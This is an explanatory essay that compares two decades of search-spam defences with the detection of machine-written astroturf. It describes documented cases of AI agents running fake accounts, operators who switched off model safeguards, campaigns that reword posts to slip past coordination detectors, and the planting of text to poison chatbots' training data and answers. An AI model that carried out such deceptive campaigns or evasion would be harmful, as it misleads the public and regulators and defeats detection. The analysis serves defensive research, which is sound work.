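# What two decades of search engine spam fighting predict for detecting machine-written astroturf

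## What are search engine spam and astroturf, and why compare them?

Search engine spam, also called web spam or spamdexing, means pages, links or clicks made to win a page a higher place in search results than it deserves. Astroturf, named after the brand of artificial grass, means fake grassroots opinion: messages from one hidden organiser that look like the independent opinions of many people. Fake grassroots campaigns are older than the web, but they became much cheaper to run once language models, programs that produce fluent text on request, could write the messages. Machine-written astroturf is astroturf whose text comes from such a model, whether software or people run the accounts. Search companies have fought spam since the 1990s, and they and academic researchers have published evidence on which defences worked and for how long. That evidence may help predict which defences against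 machine-written astroturf will last.

### Search engine spam

Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina, two Stanford computer scientists, wrote the definition of search engine spam that later surveys borrow. Their definition, in Davison (2005), *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, covers any deliberate human action meant to give a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", considering the page's true value. Their example is a search for "Kaiser pharmacy", which people presumably typed to find a pharmacy belonging to the American health provider Kaiser Permanente. The second result on a major search engine was a page from techdictionary.com, a site with a few lines of term definitions, probably copied from a real dictionary, and thousands of pages that repeated the same content and linked to dozens of other pages.

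This definition depends heavily on the meaning of "true value." Every business wants people to find its pages, and search engines tolerate some tuning. In *Adversarial Web Search*, Castillo and Davison (2011) call the boundary fuzzy and cite a rule of thumb from 2001 that a practice is not spam if the site owner would do it even without search engines, or if a search engine has given written permission for it. A clear page title passes this test, but thousands of copies of the same dictionary page do not.

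Most spammers do it for money, though some have political aims. During the 2004 US presidential election, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page as the first result because bloggers around the world had coordinated their links to put it there. The bloggers were real people acting sincerely, so the case is hard to classify as either spam or astroturf.

### Astroturf

*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) quotes a 2022 definition of astroturf from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: content that appears to be organic "support or opposition to a message, while concealing its true origin".

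The best documented American case dates from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, was about to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Federal agencies have to take public comments into account, and the FCC received about 22 million. Four years later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). WNKY's *NY AG* reports that an industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or just under 50 cents each. The purpose, according to internal documents quoted in The Republic's *NY AG*, was to provide the FCC's chairman with "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The firms that were supposed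 to recruit willing signers copied names and addresses they already held, and one company used stolen data that had been posted online, according to Fortune (2021). One comment in favour of repeal bore the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021).

Three neighbouring things are easy to confuse with this.

Each ordinary spam message works on its own. A pill advertisement needs only one reader to click, whether or not that reader thinks a thousand other people recommend the pills. An astroturf message has almost no effect alone. It works only as one of many messages that seem to come from people who made up their own minds.

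Astroturf need not contain misinformation, which is false content. "Repeal these rules" is an opinion that plenty of people sincerely held. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) make the same point about the 46 Twitter campaigns they studied in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. They argue that the accounts deceive the audience about who is behind them and why, whether or not they are automated or spread false stories.

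Open campaigning can look very similar to astroturf from outside. A union that sends its members a form letter will produce thousands of near-identical messages, but each comes from somebody who chose to send it, and the union's role is public. Schoch and colleagues studied a German campaign in which influencers and ordinary users urged people to get vaccinated under the hashtag #allesindenArm. Although some participants coordinated openly, their accounts posted the same messages at about the same time roughly as rarely as a random sample of users did. If Broadband for America had put its name to its own campaign and collected real signatures, that campaign would have been lobbying. Some newer cases are less clear, such as the roughly 20,000 comments sent to a Southern California air regulator through a platform that, as Government Technology reported, is advertised as "AI-powered".

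### How a search engine ranks a page

A search engine has to estimate how well a page matches the words of the query and how important the page is in general. The classic measure of the match multiplies term frequency, the share of the page's words that are the search term, by inverse document frequency, which is high when few pages in the collection contain the term. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's worked example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and occurs in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, so the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. (Working systems usually take a logarithm of the second number.) A spammer can't control how many other pages mention apples, but he can double his score to 4 by typing "apple" ten more times, which makes it 16 of the page's 40 words.

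For general importance, Google's founders turned to links. Brin and Page (2012), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*, a reprint of their 1998 paper, treat a link as something like an academic citation. PageRank is the resulting score, and it depends on how many pages link to a page and on how highly those pages rank themselves:

PR(A) = (1 − d)/n + d × [ PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tk)/C(Tk) ]

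Here T1 to Tk are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, n is the number of pages on the web, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. A page's score is the sum of the shares it receives, multiplied by d, plus a small amount that every page gets. Brin and Page left out the division by n, so their scores add up to n, not to one as they wrote. Later textbooks include the division.

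They also described PageRank using a surfer who clicks links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there.

*Link Analysis*, a textbook chapter, works through an example web of four pages. A links to B, C and D; B links to A and D; C links only to A; and D links to B and C. Without random jumps (d = 1), and with every page starting at 1/4, A has 9/24 after one round and the others have 5/24 each. After many rounds, the scores settle at 1/3 for A and 2/9 for each of the others. A scores highest because C passes its whole score to A, which also receives half of B's, for a total of 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. With d at 0.85, the scores change only slightly, to about 0.325 for A and 0.225 for each of the others.

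This score is harder to fake than a word count because a page's owner does not control who else links to it, but the owner can still inflate it. If the owner of C replaces the link to A with a link from C to itself, C's share of all the rank on this small web rises from 23 percent to 64 percent, with d at 0.8.

### From keyword stuffing to model-written pages

The contest between search engines and spammers has gone through roughly four stages.

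- Mid-1990s, keyword stuffing. The example in *Link Analysis* is a shirt seller who puts the word "movie" on his page thousands of times, in the same colour as the background, so that people looking for films end up looking at shirts.
- Late 1990s to mid-2000s, link farms. Once engines counted links, spammers created groups of pages to link to a target page and raise its rank. They also ran software that dropped links into blog comments and guestbooks.
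- Around 2010, content farms. Companies paid writers small sums for enormous numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for. The articles were original and grammatical, and mostly not worth reading. Google's Panda update of February 2011 went after them.
- 2020s, model-written pages. A language model does the content farm's work without the writers.

Castillo and Davison explain that spammers do not know the ranking formula, so their best strategy is to game any signal they believe is in it. Spammers faked each new signal the engines added, which is why the stages follow the engines' changes so closely.

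Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* reports that spam made up 6 to 22 percent of the web, depending on the study. The low and high figures aren't directly comparable, because the 6 percent is a share of English-language pages and the 22 percent is a share of hosts, meaning whole sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported earlier samples of both kinds, with spam at 6.9 and 8.1 percent of pages in crawls from 2002 and early 2003 and 18 percent of sites in August 2003. They also warned that people who label pages by hand may disagree about what counts as spam.

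Spam was unevenly distributed across the web. Spirin and Han cite one study in which 70 percent of pages in the .biz domain were spam, compared with 20 percent in .com. Spam was also concentrated where it was profitable. Another study they cite ranked 100 million pages by PageRank, and 11 of the top 20 were pornographic sites that had reached those positions through manipulation.

### Links and posts as endorsements

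The comparison between web spam and political manipulation is about twenty years old. In a paper in Davison's proceedings, Panagiotis Metaxas and Joseph DeStefano noted that ranking by links treats a link as a "vote of confidence" and rests on the unstated assumption that the voters act independently, with no prior agreement or central control. A link farm breaks that assumption. They also matched spamming methods with propaganda techniques that American analysts had catalogued around the start of the Second World War. They paired keyword stuffing with "glittering generalities", attractive words attached to a thing without evidence, and link farms with the bandwagon, the impression that everyone else has already agreed.

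Astroturf organisers also sell a bandwagon. A regulator reading comments or a user scrolling through replies assumes they are independent, just as PageRank treats links as independent. In both cases the endorsement is valuable because many separate people seem to have given it, but one person can fake it and change methods when the old ones stop working.

Astroturf differs from search engine spam in some ways that make it the harder problem. Gilad Mishne, David Carmel and Ronny Lempel, writing in the same proceedings, observe that comment spammers don't expect people to click on their links. They leave the links for the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, so their text can be gibberish. Astroturf has to seem genuine to human readers, so its organisers have always had to care about how it reads.

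A search engine can also test whether a page is useful to the person searching, but no similar test works for an opinion. A comment for or against net neutrality is acceptable if a citizen wrote it and fraudulent if a contractor did, and the words may be identical. So the evidence has to come from something other than the opinion expressed.

Search engine spammers and astroturf contractors also make money differently. Castillo and Davison quote estimates from 2005 that spammers earned about $6 for each sale of Viagra and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site. So few visitors bought anything that a spammer needed millions of page views to stay in profit. An astroturf contractor has a client who pays for volume, so the contractor does not need to sell the reader anything.

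### What it costs to remove a signal

Detection relies on signals, which are measurable traces that counterfeit endorsements leave and genuine ones mostly do not. The main question about any signal is what the adversary would have to spend or give up to remove it.

Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier, a political scientist and a security specialist, wrote in 2021 that investigators detected the FCC comment scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to generate genuine-seeming comments at scale (*Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*). Crude wording now costs next to nothing to fix. Avoiding dead signatories takes a little more work, since somebody has to check the names against death records. But if the agency phones a sample of the signatories to ask whether they wrote in, the organiser needs living people who will say yes, and that costs real money for every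 comment.

An adversary sometimes has to give up some benefit to look ordinary. Metaxas and DeStefano note that spammers avoid linking to many sites outside their own network because such links leak PageRank. A link farm that imitates an ordinary neighbourhood of the web is therefore less useful to its owner.

These costs change over time, so a defence can stop working even if no one finds a way around it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote in 2005 that running one's own link farm had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier but had become very common because domain registration and hosting had got much cheaper. Language models have similarly lowered the cost of producing original prose.

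Here, a defence survived if it was still useful after spammers adapted to it. It need not catch everything, as long as evasion stays expensive or the spam that gets through earns less. High accuracy on last year's spam is not enough, and a defence that spammers never attacked does not count. The keywords meta tag, a hidden field in which site owners listed their own topics, clearly failed. Spammers filled it with whatever they liked, at no cost, and by 2005 search engines gave it low priority or ignored it.

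A detector's usefulness also depends on how much it harms honest people. A false positive is a genuine page, message or person that a detector wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all items that really are spam or astroturf. Schoch and colleagues linked accounts that posted or reposted the same message within a minute. Their method caught more than 80 percent of the accounts in a Russian campaign aimed at the United States and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of ordinary users. At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 accounts are fake, the detector flags about 800 fakes and 90 genuine users. If only 100 are fake, it flags about 80 fakes and 99 genuine users, so more than half of the flagged accounts are genuine. In the 2000s, something like a tenth of the web was spam, so search engines worked much closer to the first situation. A regulator that receives a large volume of messages usually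 doesn't know which situation it is in.

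## What does machine-written astroturf look like today?

Organisers have used language models in three ways. Some run their accounts with ordinary scripts and have the model write only the posts. Others hand the accounts to the model, which decides what to post and whom to answer. A third group recruits real people and gives them model-written text to post under their own names. Most published cases are of the first kind.

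### Scripted accounts with model-written posts

The best-known early case is fox8, a network of more than a thousand fake accounts on Twitter (now X) that two Indiana University researchers, Yang and Menczer, described in 2023. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, added stolen images, and replied to and retweeted one another. They promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news sites, which makes fox8 closer to ordinary spam than to astroturf, although astroturf contractors also sell networks of accounts that interact with one another. Yang and Menczer found the accounts by searching for the phrase "as an AI language model", which some had posted by accident when ChatGPT declined a request. Text classifiers could not tell the accounts from human ones, but their coordination revealed them.

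A political operation of similar size came to light in July 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the Russian state broadcaster RT developed a bot farm and Russia's Federal Security Service ran it. The operators used AI to help create fake profiles, many of them supposedly American, and promoted messages that suited the Russian government. The department used law enforcement powers that outside researchers lack to search 968 accounts under a warrant and seize two internet domains. The FBI and Canadian and Dutch agencies published an advisory on the software, and X suspended the remaining accounts.

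A network on X during the second Trump administration shows more about wording than either of these cases. The investigations company Alethea found at least 400 accounts amplifying messages in line with the administration's leading figures and policies. "Copypasta" is internet slang for a block of text that people copy and paste. Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* calls the new version PromptPasta. Each prompt produces a batch of posts that make one point in slightly different words. Schoch and colleagues' test for identical messages would miss the original posts in such a batch. A looser test that matched on meaning would start to catch sincere supporters, who tend to say similar things.

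### Agents that run the accounts

An agent is a language model that operates software and carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. The main evidence that organisers have given agents control of fake accounts comes from a New York Times investigation, Frenkel, Tan and Volz's *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026). US officials and security researchers told the reporters that groups in Iran, China and Israel had run hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts on their own and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. They ran on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, and in most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards against this kind of use. US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the Chinese and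 Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private companies. The reporters describe the campaigns as crude.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, disputes its part in the story. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the company ran roughly 1,000 accounts with agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the Times that the work was defensive research into how people might misuse poorly safeguarded models. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt only to inflame the argument. Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked. If he is right, the agents did not open the accounts themselves. He added that the agents' comments were not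 very successful at raising engagement.

Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) probably describes the same Iranian network as the Times, since both give a following of just under 80,000. Meta removed only 35 accounts. They posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, and shared anti-Republican memes, some of them AI-made. The operators also offered to make content with politicians and news outlets, but none accepted. Axios mentions AI content but no agents. Two or three people could run 35 accounts by hand, so any agents would have saved the operators little work.

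Three weeks before the Times story, Meta judged that hostile groups had not yet used agents extensively at scale. But Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a for-hire network in Israel whose automation fell between a script and an agent. The network had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and apparently served several clients at once, with different messages for France, Togo, Australia and elsewhere. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets or activists, while clusters of automated accounts used a model to write comments that fitted each post, to make the main accounts look popular. The operators called this "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and the operators spent only around $100 on advertising. Meta found the network during a wider investigation of the region.

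### Real people with supplied text

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people post machine-written text. An organiser sends out one instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill. A model turns it into thousands of different posts, each fitted to the background and usual style of the member who will publish it, and the member approves the post with a tap or two. Botnets and troll farms both use fake identities, botnets with automated text and troll farms with paid staff. Cyborg propaganda uses real identities, and no single post obviously lies about who is speaking, but the campaign misleads readers about how independently the speakers reached their opinions.

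Software for organising astroturf is almost a decade old. An app called Act.IL, active until 2022, coordinated volunteers who amplified political messages. Kunst and colleagues also cite an investigation of LogiVote, a platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post from their own account, with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. For other commercial tools, they rely on the vendors' advertising, which they treat as evidence of what the vendors offer, not of how campaigns have used it.

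Whether a campaign of this type is astroturf depends on what it hides. Kunst and colleagues take seriously the argument that such tools work like a union, letting ordinary people with small followings act together against elites whom the platforms already favour. They also consider the worry that members become mouthpieces, following instructions their readers never see. The same question applies to the model-assisted comments sent to the Southern California air regulator.

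Phoning a sample of signatories works well against the other designs but is useless here, because the signatories are real people who will confirm that they sent the comment. Unlike a botnet operator, the organiser must first recruit these people and keep them willing to post.

### Why swarms might escape detection

The most discussed forecast, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026), defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied tones, and adapt to responses as they arrive. The agents need little supervision and work across several platforms.

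They argue that agents can remove the similarity that platforms now use to find coordinated accounts. Accounts in old botnets posted the same words at the same hours because one script ran them all, so their activity was too similar to be independent. Agents can give each account its own face, slang and posting rhythm. Agents can also try many versions of a message, keep the ones people respond to, and stay in a community for months until they seem to belong there.

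Varying surface details may not remove everything that gives a network away. Accounts working for one client still have to push that client's message at the client's targets, and they may share hardware, internet connections or suppliers. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for unusual coordination as the first line of defence against swarms. They expect it to raise attackers' costs but never to be foolproof, and they expect attackers to respond by imitating the statistics of real grassroots movements.

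A second part of the forecast is shakier. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to limits of human-run operations that AI can remove. But the campaign may have had little effect because few people outside a small group followed its accounts, and better writing alone does not attract followers.

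Early evidence on how well agents imitate people is mixed. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of model-run bots and compared them with data on real bots and real people. Both the language and the pattern of connections differed from the real data. However, an operator who kept losing accounts would have a stronger reason than the researchers to tune the bots.

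### How crude most known networks are

Most of the networks that investigators have documented look nothing like a swarm. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed influence operations for Graphika, a company that tracks them, and found that AI had made the operations faster and bigger but not better. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published articles that still contained its instructions to the model. A network called Falsos Amigos passed off stories from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as its own, and some still had CGTN's logo on the picture.

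Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign by November 2025, although leaked papers from the Chinese company GoLaxy described plans for one. Kunst and colleagues read the same leak as documenting campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Company documents are better evidence of plans than of results, so Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's more cautious reading seems right, at least for the period before the Times investigation.

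Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* is less reassuring. The American contractor trained classifiers to find covert pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X and compared their behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each group stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 accounts, and the company saw little sign of agents opening new ones. But the accounts halved their output and slowed down, and more of the pro-Russia ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. A sleep schedule is very easy to fake, though posting half as much does lose the operator some reach. The typical account got one like, reply or share for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, though, about 15 pro-Russia accounts had tens of thousands of followers and many genuine likes, and they wrote much of what the rest passed on.

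In the largest study, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined Chinese-language accounts in the part of X that the platform's software labels as Japanese, from May 2024 to March 2026. They counted a wording as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. This gave 734,173 accounts and about 495 million posts.

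The median account lasted about 1.8 days from first post to last, and the median gap between one account's creation and the next was 8.9 seconds. Thirty texts made up 40 percent of everything they posted. Get-rich offers and other appeals for money accounted for 22.6 percent of posts and political claims for 0.038 percent, or about 188,000 posts. One surge, in November 2024, came two days after a car attack killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, but the posts seem to have had more to do with money than with burying the news. Of 207,534 coordinated posts with text in that period, three used words specific to the attack. X had changed its rules for paying users a few days earlier, and the coordinated posts mentioned payouts about seven times as often as posts from ordinary Chinese-language accounts did. Ichikawa and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because ordinary Chinese-language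 accounts also surged that day.

X had already suspended 96.8 percent of the coordinated accounts by the time the researchers checked. Most of this activity is commercial spam, so it shows that old-fashioned copying is still very common on X but does not show that astroturf is crude.

### Posts written for AI answers

Some organisers have started writing for AI models instead of people. A chatbot's answer can draw on text from the model's training data or on pages it looks up when someone asks a question. An organiser who plants enough forum posts praising a product or repeating a claim may get that message into the answer, where readers don't see the accounts that posted it.

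Schroeder and colleagues call the training route "LLM grooming". Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copied the same articles across hundreds of domains. They infer that the network was built for the programs that collect text for AI models, because its sites were awkward to use and had few human visitors. On the lookup route, the Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) has evidence that models occasionally answer with direct links to websites and social media posts that belong to foreign information operations.

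It is uncertain how much planted text is needed to change a model's answers. Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001 percent of the medical text in a model's training data with misinformation. The model gave measurably more harmful answers, and standard tests did not detect the change. But the researchers put the false text directly into the training data, whereas a political organiser's posts have to get past any filtering by the developer and compete with many genuine posts on the same subject.

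A forum suits this purpose better than a new website because it already has a reputation and anyone can post. Blog comments suited link spammers in the 2000s for the same reason. As with comment spam, the posts don't need to persuade the people who happen to read them, or attract likes or followers. Investigators often judge an operation a failure because hardly anyone engaged with it, but low engagement is very weak evidence that posts of this kind failed.

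### The operations nobody caught

These are only the cases that people caught, and people catch careless operators first. fox8 was discovered through a phrase that a more careful operator would have filtered out. Ichikawa and colleagues searched for repeated wording and acknowledge that their method cannot detect networks that use AI to vary their phrasing. Two Six Technologies excluded accounts that post only about another country's politics and never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, but a careful astroturf account would behave that way.

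The same problem affects Meta's conclusion that behavioural detection still works. Every network in its August report used generative AI in some form, and Meta found them all through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. This is good evidence that AI-written text does not hide a network from those methods, but weak evidence about networks that leave no such traces, because the report would not include them.

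Companies that provide models can detect some operations from how their customers use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, an American radio station, the report included nine influence operations, some with hundreds of accounts made to look like ordinary people, and Anthropic said it may notice a campaign while the organisers are still building it. But a provider can see only its own customers' activity, and the operators in the Times investigation used models that anyone can download and run on private computers.

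Researchers have also measured model-written text outside exposed networks. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran two detectors over social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. The share that the detectors confidently marked as machine-generated rose from 0.93 percent in 2021 to 1.85 percent in 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so much of the 2021 figure must be false alarms, machine translation or output from older programs. The posts are also not a random sample, because fact-checkers pick ones that are already spreading or look suspicious. A rougher method, based on how far the detectors' average scores had risen, put the 2023 share between 1.5 and 15 percent.

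## Which text signals caught search spam, and why did they wear out?

Search engines had to deal with machine-written text long before language models. In the early 2000s, spammers filled pages using scripts that shuffled keywords or pasted together other people's sentences, and researchers looked for the traces these scripts left. By 2006, a program that combined dozens of these traces caught about six spam pages in seven. But most of the traces came from careless generation, so a more careful spammer could avoid them.

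### Statistical oddities

*Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, a 2004 Microsoft paper by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, proposed looking for spam among statistical outliers. People make web pages of different lengths and edit them occasionally, whereas a script makes thousands of pages from one pattern. The researchers measured a property across a large collection of pages, plotted how often each value occurred, and found that the pages at the extremes were very likely to be spam.

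Manasse, Fetterly and Najork (2006) describe several signs of spam in their patent application, *Content evaluation*. Scripts tended to produce long host names (the part of a web address that names the site) full of dots, dashes and digits. Spirin and Han report that 80 of the 100 longest host names in the 2004 study belonged to adult sites and 11 to sites about credit. Spammers also pointed thousands or even millions of host names at a single machine, so that links among their own pages looked like endorsements from separate sites. Some spam sites had nearly the same number of words on every page, and others had pages whose content changed completely between visits. Spirin and Han report that rapid change alone had a success rate of 97.2 percent on the most volatile spam hosts.

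Some outliers were legitimate sites. The patent application acknowledges that social networks and communities of personal web pages can also have huge numbers of host names on one machine.

Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) found their most striking example of search spam by luck, as they explain in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*. While studying how fast web pages change, they noticed that German pages were about nine times as likely as others to change completely in a week. One operator was responsible, with more than a million pages on 116,654 host names that shared a single IP address. His script built each page anew at every visit from German sentences, and because the sentences were grammatical, the extracts in search results looked normal. The researchers would have missed him if the script had always returned the same page for the same URL, which takes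 a line or two of code. Most of their other statistical tests would not have flagged the site.

### Shared phrases

The standard method of finding near-copies is shingling, which Andrei Broder and colleagues applied to the web in 1997. It compares pages by the short phrases they share.

The comments "the agency should repeal these rules today" and "the agency should repeal these rules now" each contain seven overlapping three-word phrases, if the text loops from the last word back to the first. Four of these phrases, from "the agency should" to "repeal these rules", occur in both comments. The other three in each contain the changed word. That makes ten distinct phrases, four of them shared, so the similarity is 4/10, or 40 percent.

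Fetterly and colleagues compared samples of five-word phrases, because comparing every phrase on a hundred million pages would take too long. A fingerprinting function turns each phrase into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same phrase. They ran 84 such functions over each page and kept the smallest number from each function. Any phrase is equally likely to yield the smallest number, so the chance that two pages have the same smallest number for a given function equals the share of phrases they have in common. For the two comments above, about 34 of the 84 numbers should match.

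They then split the 84 numbers into six runs of 14 and counted two pages as near-duplicates if at least two whole runs matched. Pages with 96.5 percent of their phrases in common pass this test more than 95 percent of the time, and pages with less than 82.5 percent in common rarely do. Earlier studies had found that about a third of all web pages were near-duplicates of another page.

Shingling still catches a copied page after small edits. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word page leaves 91 of its 96 five-word phrases intact, but changing every fifth word leaves none. In 2005, changing that many words meant paying someone to rewrite the page or using software that swapped in synonyms and often garbled the sentence. A language model can reword the whole page in one request, which is how the PromptPasta networks avoid repeating themselves.

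Each German page was a new shuffle, so none was a near-copy of any one page. To catch them, Fetterly and colleagues counted how many of a page's 84 sampled phrases also occurred on at least four other pages. Most of the German pages scored between 50 and 80, but many ordinary pages also scored high because menus and copyright notices repeat across the web. The most common phrase in a crawl from 2004 was "4 5 6 7 8", and the first phrase that pointed to spam ranked 36th.

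Averaging the count over a whole site worked better. Among sites with high averages, many pages and little variation from page to page, the German spammer ranked first. But a weather site whose forecasts reused a small stock of phrases was second, and the reference site about.com was third. Nine of the top fifteen were the weather site and other sites that fill templates from a database. The method finds text assembled from parts, which many honest publishers also produce.

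### Comments that do not fit the post

A blog comment can also be checked against the post it appears under. A spammer promoting a casino will leave the same link under posts about gardening and tax law. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, in Davison's proceedings, proposed comparing the words of the post, the comment and the page the comment links to. In their experiment, they had time to compare only the post and the comment.

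The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(w) × log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

Here p(w) is the fraction of the comment's words that are w, q(w) is the same fraction for the post, and the sum runs over all words. If "casino" makes up 5 percent of a comment but only 0.01 percent of the post, it adds 0.05 × ln(500), or about 0.31, to the score. A word equally common in both adds nothing. To avoid dividing by zero when a word is missing from the post, they mixed in a small amount of the word's general frequency on the web. They then fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores under each post and classed the comments in the higher-scoring group as spam. The method needs no labelled examples.

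"Blocking Blog Spam with Language Model Disagreement" reports a test on 50 blog posts with 1,024 comments, 692 of them spam. At its best setting, the method classified 83 percent of the comments correctly, compared with 68 percent for labeling everything spam. It also wrongly flagged 87 of the 332 genuine comments, or 26 percent. Many of the misclassified comments were short remarks such as "That sounds cool", and most of those contained no link to another site. A search engine that only ignores links in flagged comments loses little from these errors, but a moderator who deletes flagged comments would remove about a quarter of the genuine ones.

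Spammers could evade a test for irrelevant comments by copying phrases from each post into their comments. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel point out that this creates a new trace, because a search engine could then find comments on dozens of unrelated subjects all linking to one site. Astroturf comments rarely include such a link, and they are written to be on topic, so the relevance test would not catch them.

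### Combining weak signals

Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, put the text signals together. They drew 17,168 English pages at random from about 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, and labelled each one by hand. They judged 2,364 of them, or 13.8 percent, to be spam. Then they measured how the chance of spam varied with properties of the text:

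- Titles of 24 words or more belonged to spam more often than not, though only 1.2 percent of pages had one.
- Spammers ran words together, as in "freemp3", to catch people who left out the space in a search. Half the pages whose words averaged eight letters were spam, and so was every sampled page whose words averaged ten.
- Repetitive pages shrink more when a computer compresses them. A typical page shrank to about half its size. Of those that shrank to a quarter or less, 70 percent were spam.
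- Pages made from random dictionary words contained too few common words such as "the".

They also measured how predictable the wording was. For every run of three words on a page, they looked up how often it occurred in the whole collection and averaged the results:

score = −(1/k) × Σ log P(run)

Here k is the number of three-word runs on the page, and P(run) is that run's share of all three-word runs in the collection. Random text scores high because its word combinations are rare, and text that repeats stock phrases scores low. Spam was more common among pages with very high or very low scores. Some current detectors of model-written text also measure how predictable the wording is.

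No signal was good enough alone. Compression, the best of them, caught 660 of the 2,364 spam pages and wrongly flagged 364 genuine ones. So Ntoulas and colleagues trained a decision tree, a program that puts each page through a series of threshold tests, such as whether its wording score exceeds 13.73. They improved it by boosting, which gives more weight in each new tree to the pages that earlier trees misclassified, and combined the results of ten trees. They trained on nine-tenths of the sample and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every page had been tested.

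The boosted version caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86.2 percent. It made 526 errors, missing 327 spam pages and wrongly flagging 199 genuine ones. The sample had 14,804 genuine pages, so the false positive rate was 1.3 percent. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged pages that really were spam, was 91 percent (2,037 of 2,236).

### The same classifier when spam is rare

The 91 percent precision depends on the share of pages that were spam. If only 1 percent were spam and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 86 of the 100 spam pages in a set of 10,000. It would also flag 1.3 percent of the 9,900 genuine pages, or about 133. Precision would fall to 86 out of 219, or 39 percent, so most of the flagged pages would be genuine. On the .biz domain, where about 70 percent of pages were spam, the same error rates would give a precision of 99 percent.

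Spirin and Han's survey gives the classifier a true negative rate of 97.8 percent, which would mean that it wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of genuine pages. In the original paper, 97.8 percent is the precision on non-spam pages, or the share of pages passed as genuine that really were. The true negative rate was 98.7 percent. If 1 percent of pages were spam, the survey's small error would lower the classifier's estimated precision on spam from 39 percent to 28 percent.

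MSN Search had already removed or avoided some spam before the researchers drew their sample, so the easiest cases were probably missing, which would have made the test harder. But the test was also easier than real use, because the spammers had never seen the classifier, and pages from one month cannot show how they would have responded to it.

### Why careful spammers got through

Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to respond. They wrote that some of their methods "may be easily fooled by spammers", for instance by adding common words to a meaningless page, and that performance might decline over time. They thought it would be fairly hard to fool all the signals at once. The table shows what spammers had to do to remove each one.

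| Signal | Why spam pages had it | What the spammer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Content that changes at every visit | The script chose sentences afresh each time | Return the same page for the same address |
| Long, cluttered host names | A script made up the names | Choose shorter names |
| Near-identical pages | One text served for many pages | Reword every page throughout |
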